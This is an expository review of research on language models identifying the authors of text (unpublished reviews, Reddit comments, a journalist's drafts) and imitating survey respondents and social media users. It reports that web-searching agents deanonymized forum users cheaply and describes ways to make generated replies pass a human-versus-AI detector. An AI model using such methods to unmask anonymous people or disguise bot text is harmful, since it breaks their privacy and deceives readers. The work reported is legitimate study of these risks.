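*Language Models Model Us* tested what a model can infer about people who have written less than Gwern. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles from 2012. They then asked it questions, such as whether the author was male or female, and recorded the probability it gave each possible answer. The baseline in the table below always predicts each answer's share of the general population. The Brier score measures the squared error of the probabilities, from 0 for perfect predictions to 2 for the worst possible.

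| Trait | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier | GPT-3.5 Brier | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Education | 56% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age (up to 30, or over) | 53% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

The raw probabilities for age and sexuality were worse than the baseline's. Calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right, brought all five Brier scores below the baseline's. So the answers contained information about age and sexuality, but the raw probabilities didn't match the model's accuracy.

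People describe themselves in dating profiles, which makes it easier to infer who wrote them. Leaving out profiles with words that gave away the author's gender lowered accuracy on gender only from 90% to 88%. Accuracy on gender was 80% for student essays about set topics, which were too recent to be in the training data.

*Beyond Memorization*, an earlier study by Staab and colleagues (2023), ran a similar test on Reddit posts with several models and found that larger models were consistently better at inferring the writer's traits. *Language Models Model Us* also summarises a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which simple linear classifiers predicted age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a model's internal activity with 94% to 98% accuracy, although the conversations were written by another model playing invented people. With 19 real users, accuracy rose from about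 55% to 80% as the conversation went on. This would be expected if the model updates its guess about the writer with each new message, but the users could see the guesses and may have changed how they wrote.

### Writers who test the models on themselves

Some users call this ability truesight. The essay *Truesight* argues that most of the evidence consists of striking anecdotes, which show that models can infer who is writing but not how often they do.

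In one such story, the blogger dynomight pasted an unpublished post into ten models and asked who had written it. Only Kimi K2 and Claude 4.5 Opus got it right. Five others named Scott Alexander, a better-known blogger, and three each named somebody else. When a commenter pointed out that one answer per model proves little, dynomight described a second round in which the prompt ruled out Scott Alexander. Claude was right again, Kimi K2 answered "A", and the rest were still wrong.

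Somebody else replied that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B did better. Given the post and the word "Author:", it continued with "dynomiiiiiiiiiight", and a few more samples gave similar results. The extra letters probably came from an old subscribe form on the blog, which spelled the name that way. The model had recognised the blog, but the prompt also resembled a copied web page, where such a form might well come next. The assistants had a different prompt, and none of them was built from the same base model, so the result doesn't show that base models are better at identifying authors.

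In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported a much stronger result with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. SFist's *writer discovers claude opus can identify her from 125 words of unpublished work* (2026) dates the first post to 17 April and describes a private test in which Piper gives each new model 1,000 unpublished words and asks who wrote them. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (Piper, 2026) reports that the model identified her from only 125 words of a draft column. It also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a 15-year-old college application essay.

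Others soon tested whether Claude could identify them from their writing. According to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), the columnist Megan McArdle found that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to identify her. Stevens (2026) reports in *Claude knows who you are* that Opus 4.7 reliably identified him too, although he is a very minor figure online and the model claimed not to know him.

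Account information can reveal a user's identity, so Piper repeated the test through the API and on a friend's computer, and got the same result. One of Piper's readers kept getting wrong names because the model was guessing from a list of favourite writers in their settings. After they deleted the list, the model named Piper every time. In the discussion *claude knows who you are*, a commenter says that Claude can identify them from their custom instructions alone.

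Another reader suggested that the model had simply learned that Piper plays this guessing game. Mills similarly suggests in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that Piper is the best-known writer in a niche with its own style, so a model that recognised only the niche would still say "Kelsey Piper". Claude's failures in Piper's tests fit this explanation. It couldn't identify Piper's friends who publish little, but from one friend's chat messages it guessed Piper and another member of the same channel. It seems to have recognised a circle of people and named its more visible members.

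Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists reports from 2026 with titles such as "Claude-4.7-Opus Can Truesight Linch". The collection can't show how often models succeed, because writers whom a model misidentifies have less reason to post about it.

### Unpublished reviews and new comments

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave each model a single text, without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates, and scored every answer. Their largest dataset consists of 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for the machine-learning conference ICML 2020. The conference never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models can't have learned the answers in training. Only the conference's program co-chair, who co-wrote the study, had access to the reviews.

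Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 49%, Gemini 4 Argon 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. Random guessing from the full list of reviewers would be right far less than 1% of the time.

Fable 5.2 also gave the correct username for 31% of new Reddit comments. The results changed little when the test was repeated five times, with the model right every time for 25% of the comments and wrong every time for 63%. Its stated confidence was also informative, since across the public texts it was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of 25% or more.

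Fable 5.2 was much better at identifying people who had published more. It identified 2% of comments from accounts with no other activity in that forum over the past year, but 69% from accounts with more than 500 posts there. For fiction, it identified 4% of stories by authors without a profile on the book site Goodreads, and all of those by authors with over 10,000 ratings. Desai and colleagues also asked the models to rate how well they knew each person, given only a name, on a scale from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it had rated 0, and 76% of those by people it had rated 3.

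This agrees with the earlier argument that training gives a model little reason to learn an obscure writer's habits. It also means the 55% applies to people who publish a lot in a field the training data probably cover well. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 named the author of 79% of comments in a forum about the C++ programming language but only 13% in one where people ask anthropologists questions.

Models identify less familiar writers more accurately when they reason for longer. Fable 5.2's accuracy on slightly familiar accounts rose from 8% at the lowest effort setting to 38% at the highest, while for very familiar accounts it stayed near 90%. A test that allows little reasoning can therefore underestimate how many writers a model can identify. Results also depend on the software used to run the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for about a quarter of the Reddit comments in Anthropic's coding tool,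 but for only 1% through the API.

### Style or subject

A model could also name the author of a paper by knowing who works on its subject. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 new papers on language processing. When asked for two researchers who work on the problem, Opus 5.5 named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time from five keywords and 53% of the time from the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, Opus 5.5 named one 76% of the time. The broad topic therefore explains little of this success, but an abstract contains both a specific idea and the authors' own wording, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

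To partly separate style from content, the researchers had Gemini rewrite texts to hide the author's style but keep the content. On a smaller set of private reviews, the accuracy of two models fell from about 41% to 15%, so most of their correct answers had depended on the wording. On Reddit texts, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 17% to 10%, and accuracy on stories and papers changed even less. A writer's choice of subject can therefore identify them even after the original wording is gone.

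Some reviewers give a more obvious clue by recommending their own papers. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of the public reviews that contained such a recommendation, compared with 17% of the others. But only 106 of 1,559 reviews contained one.

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, show how much identifying an author can depend on the paper's subject. They gave Qwen2.5-72B the title and abstract of a new paper and five names, one of them the paper's last author. When the other four were researchers from the same field, the model chose correctly 42% of the time. Human researchers scored 11%, below the 20% expected from guessing, so their score is a poor baseline for the model's.

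Gloire and Mitra also measured how often the true author appeared in the shortest list of names that together received at least half of the model's confidence. The author appeared 84% of the time when the alternatives came from unrelated fields, 62% when they came from the same field, and 52% when a second database supplied closer matches from the same field. In that last case, the lists averaged 2.78 of the five names, and a random list of that length would include the author 56% of the time. On this measure, the model could not use an abstract to distinguish its author from close colleagues.

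AI agents that search the web can identify people without using their writing style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) summarised what 338 users of the forum Hacker News had revealed about themselves, removed direct identifiers, and had AI agents search for the users online. The agents found 67% of them, and 90% of the names they gave were right, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. This is a serious threat to privacy, but the agents matched facts about jobs and interests, so their success is not evidence that a model can recognise how a person writes.

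### Bits per character

Asking a model to name the writer gives only a lower limit on what it has inferred, since the model may represent information that doesn't show up in its answers. In *Represented but misread*, for example, simple classifiers could tell from models' internal activity whether a person or an AI had written a German text, even though the models' answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round.

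In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, Gwern proposes a way to measure how much knowing who is writing helps a model predict text, without asking the model questions. The method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that translates the model's internal activity into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Gwern would first run a writer's texts on many topics through the model and keep the features that stay active throughout, which he calls a persona. He would then fix writer X's features in place while the model predicts a text by writer Y. The resulting increase in loss, in bits per character, is the value of knowing who is writing.

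Gwern gives 0.01 bits per character as a hypothetical example of such a result. At that rate, 2,000 characters (roughly 350 words) would supply the 20 bits from the earlier example of a million writers. One could then tell the model the writer's age, sex or location and measure how much of the extra loss disappears. Gwern expects a few such facts to account for most of it, and tens of thousands of subtler traits to account for the rest.

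Forcing a persona on a model could also raise the loss just by disturbing the network. A fair test would need to fix Y's own persona in the same way and compare the two losses. Stropkay and colleagues avoid the problem because each of their networks is trained on only one author. They define the distance between two authors as the extra loss when each author's network predicts the other's books, averaged over both directions. This is close to the quantity Gwern wants, but measured on separate small networks instead of one large model.

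### From recognition to imitation

Desai and colleagues tested whether a model can imitate the writers it recognises. For each of 565 Reddit accounts, they gave Opus 5.5 the username and forum, had it write two comments in that account's style, and then asked Opus 5.5 who had written them. They counted an imitation as successful if the model named the target for at least one of the two comments.

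| Rated as familiar | Recognised from real comments | Accounts | Successful imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 166 | 45% |
| Yes | No | 219 | 4% |
| No | Yes | 31 | 16% |
| No | No | 149 | 0% |

Among familiar accounts, imitation succeeded about eleven times as often when the model could also recognise the person's real comments. The knowledge that lets a model recognise a writer seems to help it write like them, and just knowing of the person is evidently not enough.

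The test is lenient, however, because the same model wrote and judged the comments. If the model wrongly associates a phrase with a user, it can use the phrase in its imitation and then recognise it as the user's. It could also succeed by mentioning the user's favourite subject. Even so, it failed for more than half of the accounts it could recognise.

Recognising a writer is easier than imitating one in one respect, because a single unusual habit can be enough to identify the writer, while a good imitation must also include their common habits, each about as often as they use it. But a model that can't name a writer may still be able to continue in their style from samples in the prompt. Recognising people is also only part of what a pollster needs, since a model might identify a retired miner from one paragraph and still be wrong about how many retired miners support the bypass.

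## Survey experiments on imitating a population's opinions

Researchers usually test how well a model imitates a population's opinions with silicon sampling, which means using a language model in place of human survey respondents. They turn the recorded traits of one real respondent into a short description, put it in a prompt with a survey question, and record the model's answer. They repeat this for each respondent, making a few thousand calls to the model, then tally the answers and compare the totals with those of the real survey.

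Most studies collect one answer, or a small block of answers, per call. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) reviewed 75 preprints that used silicon sampling between 2023 and mid-2026, and 66 of them collected answers this way. Instead of sampling answers, some researchers end the prompt with "Answer:", read the model's probabilities for the option letters "A", "B", "C" and "D", and rescale them to sum to 1.

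### Simulated American voters

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*. They used GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model that OpenAI released in 2020. Their prompts described each respondent in the first person, with sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican."

The descriptions help to correct for who wrote the training data. With V for a person's vote and B for their background, the mixture formula becomes

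P(V) = Σ_B P(V | B) · P(B)

Silicon sampling takes the distribution of backgrounds, P(B), from a representative survey rather than from their shares of the training text. It uses the model only to estimate how people with a given background vote, P(V | B). The estimated vote total is reliable only if those estimates are accurate.

Argyle and colleagues need a model to have algorithmic fidelity, which they define as how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in the model match those in human groups. They propose four criteria for it. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to infer from the answers the background of the person described in the prompt. The answers should also follow naturally from the prompt, and background, opinions and behaviour should be related as they are in human data. They set no numerical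 thresholds for these criteria.

In their first study, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Republicans or Democrats, as people had done in an earlier survey. Human judges thought that 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists came from people. The judges correctly guessed the list writer's political affiliation for 60% of the human lists and 53% of GPT-3's. Random guessing among the three options would be correct 33% of the time.

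The second study simulated respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters. The table compares GPT-3's average probability of a Republican vote with the survey's figure. It also shows how often the matching respondent had chosen the candidate that GPT-3 rated more likely.

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
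| Republican share, survey | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Votes matched, all respondents | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Votes matched, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Votes matched, independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

Much of this success is easy to explain. The descriptions included party and ideology, and a strong Republican's vote is easy to guess. GPT-3 did little better than chance for independents, whose descriptions contained fewer clues to their vote. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find this group especially hard to predict. For the 2020 election, which took place after GPT-3's training data ended, the model overestimated the Republican share by six percentage points, even though it matched more individual votes than in earlier elections.

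Newer models also rely mainly on political traits. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, gave three assistants descriptions of people that listed eight traits, including age, race, gender and church attendance. The two political traits accounted for most of the descriptions' effect on the answers.

In the third study, GPT-3 predicted a respondent's answer to a twelfth question from their answers to eleven others. Argyle and colleagues measured how strongly pairs of answers were associated using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. On average, GPT-3's values were only 0.026 below the human ones. Positive and negative errors can cancel out in that average, but the researchers also found that GPT-3 mostly reproduced which associations were strong and which were weak.

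### Base models and early assistants

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) ran a much broader test. They took 1,498 questions from the American Trends Panel, a panel of US adults that the Pew Research Center surveys regularly, and measured the probability that each of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs gave to each answer option. Their score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance divided by its maximum, so 1 is a perfect match. On this scale, Model A in the earlier table of invented models would score 0.97, and Model C, which always gave the most popular answer, would score 0.67.

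When their answers were compared with those of political moderates, OpenAI's base models ada and davinci scored 0.82 and 0.79, and the assistant text-davinci-003 scored 0.71. The assistant typically assigned more than 99% probability to one option, and its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99%. On contentious topics, its answers were close to the most common view among liberals and moderates and didn't reflect the views of people who disagreed.

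The base models matched the overall population's opinions better, but still not well. Each of the 60 demographic groups in the study, such as Democrats and people over 65, was closer to the overall population than any of the models. Telling a model which group to imitate usually improved the match modestly, but the models still represented some groups better than others.

The base models' scores also call for caution, because a model can apparently score well on this measure without having learned much about what different groups think. The ada model, one of the smallest in the study, scored higher than davinci, but unlike the other models, it did not improve when the prompt named a group.

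### Life stories in the prompt

A short list of traits fits many people, so Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, replaced the list with a life story written by a base model. They prompted the model with "Tell me about yourself", sampled at a temperature of 1, and collected about 10,000 stories. In one, the narrator is in their sixties and grew up poor in the backwoods, where breakfast was sometimes a bowl of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk.

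A story like this may not mention the narrator's education or income. Moon and colleagues therefore put each story in a prompt and asked the model the survey's demographic questions several times, which gave a probability for each possible answer. They then matched stories to real respondents. The weight of a match is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's traits:

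w(h, v) = Π_l P(d_l = t_l)

Here h is the real respondent with traits t_l, v is the simulated one, and d_l is the simulated respondent's answer to demographic question l. If the real respondent is a woman over 60 with a degree, and a story's narrator is a woman with probability 0.9, over 60 with probability 0.8 and a graduate with probability 0.5, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. One version of the method finds the best set of one-to-one matches. Another matches each real respondent to the best story for them, even if that story is already matched to someone else.

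The researchers added the real respondent's traits to the matched story and asked questions from three Pew surveys. In the best cases, the stories improved the match with human answer distributions by 18% and measures of consistency by 27% compared with shorter descriptions. Each survey contributed only six to eight questions.

Moon and colleagues found assistant models unsuitable for this task. When asked for a life story, the models gave short, evasive answers, and when given one, they answered later questions in an unrealistically positive and helpful way.

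*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) made the stories longer by replacing the single question with an interview of several questions, and used a language model to check the generated answers. *Anamnesis* (2026) turned the approach into an open-source platform that generates stories, balances their demographics and runs a survey on them.

Matching simulated respondents to survey respondents corrects only for differences in the traits that the survey records. A simulated retired miner may have the right age, sex and income but still resemble retired miners who write about their lives online more than retired miners in general.

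### Emulation and estimation

By 2026, some studies had reported that language models matched surveys well, while others had found that the models gave nearly the same answers whoever they were imitating. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers had been mixing up two tasks. In emulation, a model answers as one person at a time, and the answers form a distribution. In estimation, the model states the distribution directly, for example that 40% of Democrats would choose option A. The paper also notes that the negative results came mainly from post-trained models.

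They tested both tasks on the base and post-trained versions of three models: Qwen3 14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. The questions were 59 four-option items from a Pew survey about economic inequality. The models answered them under seven conditions: with no group named, and as Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, people with upper incomes, and Protestants.

For emulation, the base models continued an interview transcript in which the participant had just stated a trait, such as being a Democrat. The post-trained models were instructed to answer as a person with that trait. None of these prompts included the answer options. Each model answered every question 100 times in its own words, and another language model, the judge, assigned each reply to one of the four options. For estimation, the prompts included the options, and the models gave a percentage for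 each.

The table shows the average errors over the seven conditions. The last row is for a guess that gives every option 25%.

| | Emulation: total variation | Emulation: Wasserstein | Estimation: total variation | Estimation: Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
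| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Uniform guess | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

In all three pairs, the base model was better at emulation than the post-trained model, under every condition and on both measures. Post-trained models tend to repeat a few typical answers, and raising their temperature to 1.5 did not prevent this. Their replies to a question shared pairs of words 8 to 14 times as much as the base model's replies did, depending on the pair of models.

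The order reversed for estimation in two of the pairs, and the 7-billion-parameter models performed about equally. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger assistant, did best.

In the Qwen3 pair and the larger Olmo pair, the assistant's direct estimate was closer to the survey results than the base model's simulated answers, so a pollster who needs only the percentages is better off asking an assistant. Emulation is for cases where the answers themselves matter, such as a simulated interview or a discussion between simulated voters.

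Grief-Albert and colleagues also checked whether the models reproduced the differences between groups, by measuring the total variation distance between each pair of the six named groups in the models and in the human data. Differences between groups were about 70% as large in the base models as in the survey. In the post-trained models they were about twice as large, so a simulated Democrat and a simulated Republican disagreed far too much. The base models also ranked the distances between groups more accurately, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, against 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models.

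The base models' error is in the direction that the mixture argument implies. Given a cue such as "I am a Democrat", a model still gives some weight to other writers, which makes the groups' answers more alike. The true shrinkage in the gap between groups may be greater than 30%, because chance differences between small samples of answers make the groups look further apart.

These results show that base models emulate better than their post-trained versions, but not that they emulate well. On total variation, the base models beat the uniform guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They always beat it for Democrats and very liberal people, and never for Republicans or very conservative people. On Wasserstein distance they beat it in 20 of 21, so their misplaced answers were usually close to the right option. Their errors are several times those of a random sample of 100 people, which is too large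 to be explained by chance.

Some of the error may come from the judge. On 200 replies, it chose the same category as an expert from the research team 74% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge also marked 13% to 21% of the base models' replies as unusable. However, when the researchers instead used the probabilities the models gave to each answer option, which requires no judge, the Qwen3 base models again beat their post-trained versions at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

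The Pew survey dates from September 2019, but the models' training data run to 2024 or 2025. A model that perfectly imitated Americans in 2024 would therefore still show some error when compared with the survey. This affects both models in a pair, so it matters less for the comparison between them than for the size of their errors. The study also covers only one topic, on which opinion closely follows party lines, and it includes frontier-size models only in the estimation test.

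### The order of the options

Reading a model's survey answers from the probabilities of option letters is convenient, but models often prefer a letter regardless of the answer it stands for. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, most of them base models. All 43 showed a substantial bias in how often they chose "A", especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer.

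Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 80% on every two-option question. When asked about sex, it seems to represent a population that is 80% male if "male" is listed first, and 80% female if "female" is listed first. Averaging over both orders gives 50% each, which is almost exactly right, although the model has used no knowledge of the population. Averaging also gives 50% when the question is whether somebody gave birth in the past year, which is far too high.

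The real models behaved much like this. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over different orders of the answer choices, the base models' answers to every question were close to uniform. On average, they were no closer to the census data for the whole country or any state than to a uniform distribution.

A model that gives near-uniform answers can also seem to favour a group, because it will look most like the group whose own answers are most evenly spread. In the Pew data that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, the total variation distance from a uniform guess is 0.250 for Republicans and 0.325 for Democrats, so a program that picked answers at random would seem to represent Republicans better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this effect explains much of the apparent agreement between models and particular groups, including on surveys from earlier research. It may also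 be a simpler explanation for why the base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested resembled moderate and lower-income people, which they had suggested was due to who writes on the internet.

A larger model can be more sensitive to the order of answer options. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Llama 2 scored 24.9 for this effect at 7 billion parameters and 45.8 at 13 billion.

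In their main test, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not describe a respondent in the prompt, so their results are weak evidence of what a detailed description can achieve. Their criticism also applies less to studies that avoid option letters. Argyle and colleagues read the probabilities of the candidates' names in the voting study, and Grief-Albert and colleagues let the models answer freely. Researchers who need letters can shuffle the options and check whether the answers change.

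### Averages without the spread

Matching people's average answer is easier than matching how much they disagree. Lam and colleagues had the assistant GPT-5.4 imitate 2,012 Singaporeans who took the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They described each person to the model by 14 traits, such as age, religion, job and home language. The 27 questions were about the effects of immigration and whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion are justifiable.

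They compared "slow" sampling, in which each call contained one question or a small block of related questions, with "fast" sampling, in which a single call contained all the questions. On average, the simulated means were off by 0.40 standard deviations with slow sampling and 0.37 with fast, which many researchers would consider tolerable.

However, the standard deviations of the simulated answers averaged only 24% of the human ones with the slow method and 23% with the fast method. On eight of the 27 questions, every simulated respondent gave the same answer under both methods. For example, all of them said that benefit fraud is never justifiable, which is 1 on a scale from 1 to 10. The real Singaporeans averaged 2.51, with a standard deviation of 2.20. The simulated answers varied most realistically on homosexuality, with at most 70% of the human spread.

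A pollster who looked only at averages would miss how little the simulated answers vary. With so little variation, people would appear to agree almost unanimously on questions that divide them, and the smallest groups of dissenters would disappear. Lam and colleagues recommend the fast method to anyone who uses silicon sampling despite these problems, because it was no worse overall, cost half as much and took about a seventh of the time.

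Some of the variation may be missing because assistants avoid disreputable answers. Chapala and colleagues found that assistants lean towards socially approved answers on sensitive topics. Asking in more neutral wording what "this respondent" would think brought two of their three models closer to the human data, but most of the average improvements were not reliable beyond the ten questions they tested.

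### Which answers go together

A simulation can also get each question right but combine the answers unrealistically. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on musical taste in *Tastes without distinction*. They used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to simulate the 9,249 respondents to a 2012 US survey on the arts 60 times each, producing 554,940 simulated respondents. Each one said which of 17 genres they liked.

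The simulated respondents liked between 40% and 46% of the genres on average, depending on the model, while real respondents liked only 24%. For example, 26% of real respondents liked gospel, compared with at least 76% of simulated ones.

The average association between two genres was about the same in the simulation as in the survey (a Cramér's V of 0.25 against 0.26), but the models associated the wrong genres. Across all 136 pairs, the simulated associations had almost no correlation with the real ones (0.06). People who like blues also tend to like classic rock, but this association fell from 0.40 in the survey to 0.04 in the simulation. The association between hip-hop and bluegrass rose from 0.07 to 0.61. These figures pool three models whose simulated respondents liked some genres at very different rates. Pooling such models can itself distort associations, so the figures may exaggerate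 how badly any one model did.

The simulations also exaggerated differences in taste between groups. With other traits held constant, women were 11 percentage points more likely than men to enjoy Broadway musicals in the survey and about 56 points more likely in the simulated data. Income had almost no relationship with liking classical music among real respondents but a clear one among simulated respondents. Real women liked country music slightly more than real men did, but this less stereotypical difference nearly vanished in the simulated data.

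Ma and colleagues suggest that models learn what people write about taste, for example that opera is for the elite. They also suggest that such text contains little about what the same person likes across many genres. This would help to explain why models do better on politics, where people state their views and party together. The researchers present this as a conjecture, and their design could not test it.

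*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compares whole respondents instead of pairs of answers. A simulation can get the totals for every question right without producing realistic respondents. For example, if half the population says yes to all ten questions in a survey and the other half says no to all ten, a program that answers each question by tossing a coin will get all ten totals right. But only one in 512 of its simulated respondents will give the same answer ten times, so a sample of 100 will probably contain nobody who resembles a real person.

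Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions from the World Values Survey and 100 from ANES, both with US respondents. For each real respondent, they measured the distance to the simulated respondent with the most similar answers. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances from each real respondent to the nearest other real respondent. This ratio, the respondent coverage gap, is about 1 if the simulated sample is as good as a second human sample, and rises as real respondents get further from the nearest simulated one.

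The study compared six assistants with simple statistical programs. One drew each answer independently from the distribution of human answers to that question. Another, a Gaussian copula, also accounted for correlations between pairs of answers.

| | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
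| Six assistants | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Six assistants, totals corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six assistants did worse than independent draws, which ignore any connection between one answer and the next. This comparison favours the statistical programs, because the researchers fitted them to the same human answers they were trying to reproduce. The last row is fairer to the models, because the researchers adjusted the assistants' answers so that the totals for each question matched the human ones. Every assistant then beat the independent draws, so their answers partly reflect which opinions go together, but none beat the copula.

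Llama-3.3-70B and two of Google's models stayed too close to typical respondents and missed the unusual ones. On ANES, the other three assistants also produced people unlike anyone in the survey. Simulating more people helped only slowly. Even with 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, the three models that Kumagae and Kaneko tested at this scale remained above 1.

In the main test, each prompt contained at most three of a respondent's earlier answers. When Kumagae and Kaneko included them all, the gap shrank for every model on both surveys, but it always stayed larger than the copula's. This fits the earlier argument that answers become more consistent as a conversation gives more evidence about who is speaking.

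Lam and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Kumagae and Kaneko all tested assistants, so we can't assume their figures hold for base models. A base model's answers vary more, which should help with the missing spread, but this doesn't ensure that each simulated respondent gives a realistic combination of answers. Kumagae and Kaneko also didn't test life stories. Running their measure on base models with backstories like those of Moon and colleagues would show whether a richer description makes individual respondents more realistic or only improves the totals.

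## Text experiments on imitating communities and genres

Early work on imitating communities tested models with survey questions. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned separate models on tweets by committed supporters of each US party, and found that the models' responses matched survey results much better than several baselines did. A survey answer can only be one of a few options, while a generated forum post can differ from real ones in length, spelling, vocabulary, tone and content. Later experiments examine such prose, usually by giving a model some real text, having it continue or reply, and comparing the result with what a person wrote at the same point.

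### Replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies to social media messages in place of real users. They used 20 real replies from each of 250 users of X, 492 users of Reddit's r/politics forum and 59 clusters of similar Bluesky accounts. Four models were base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and Apertus 8B), and the other five were post-trained.

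To measure how human the generated replies looked, the researchers mixed them with an equal number of human replies. They then trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, to tell the two apart, and tested it on replies it had not seen.

They tried five set-ups. The simplest was a prompt asking for a concise reply, and each of the others added one thing to the set-up before it.

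| Addition | Effect on the detector's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A description of the user, which GPT-4o wrote from their earlier replies | Little change, or a slight rise |
| Ten of the user's earlier replies | Down by about 2 to 6 points |
| Related earlier posts by the user | Down by about 2 to 10 points |
| Fine-tuning on the training data | Mixed, with large rises for some base models |

When models were given only the description, which Pagan and colleagues treat as the standard method, the detector was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. Each model's best set-up typically lowered the detector's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The base models were almost always the hardest to detect, with detection accuracy of 75% to 85%, and every model was hardest to detect on X.

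Samples probably help more than descriptions because they show details that a description can leave out, such as what a user's sarcasm looks like in replies. Fine-tuning helped the post-trained models most, which suggests that much of its benefit comes from removing a style that base models don't have.

The researchers then had each model write 20 candidate replies to every message. A second classifier, which used simple features such as word count, punctuation and sentiment, picked the candidate most likely to pass as human. This usually lowered BERT's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, and in some cases by more than 15 for Apertus, but accuracy never fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Qwen 2.5, a post-trained model, often improved very little, apparently because its 20 candidates were too similar.

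Llama 3.1 70B did no better than the much smaller models. However, it was the only large model in the study, and a larger model's advantage is hard to detect in a one-sentence reply.

Before the improvements, a score for toxicity, or abusive language, was one of the best clues for telling nearly every model's text from human text on all three platforms. On X, the numbers of hashtags and emojis were also useful clues. The best set-ups mostly corrected those numbers, and average word length became the most useful clue. Toxicity remained useful and rose in the ranking on X and Reddit, though a feature can rise simply because others have dropped out.

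Pagan and colleagues also counted words from 194 categories of topics and emotions. The best set-ups removed many of the differences from human text, but some models still differed in positive emotion on X and Bluesky and in negative emotion on Reddit. The base models Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus, when given only the description in the prompt, were among the hardest to detect, yet they differed from human users in more categories than most other models did.

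### Sounding human and saying the right thing

A generated reply can sound like a person on the forum without saying what that person would have said. Pagan and colleagues compared the generated replies with the real ones using embeddings that represent the meaning of a text rather than its author. The table shows the median cosine similarity.

| | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the user only | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
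| Best set-up, candidate most likely to pass as human | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Best set-up, candidate closest in meaning to the real reply | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

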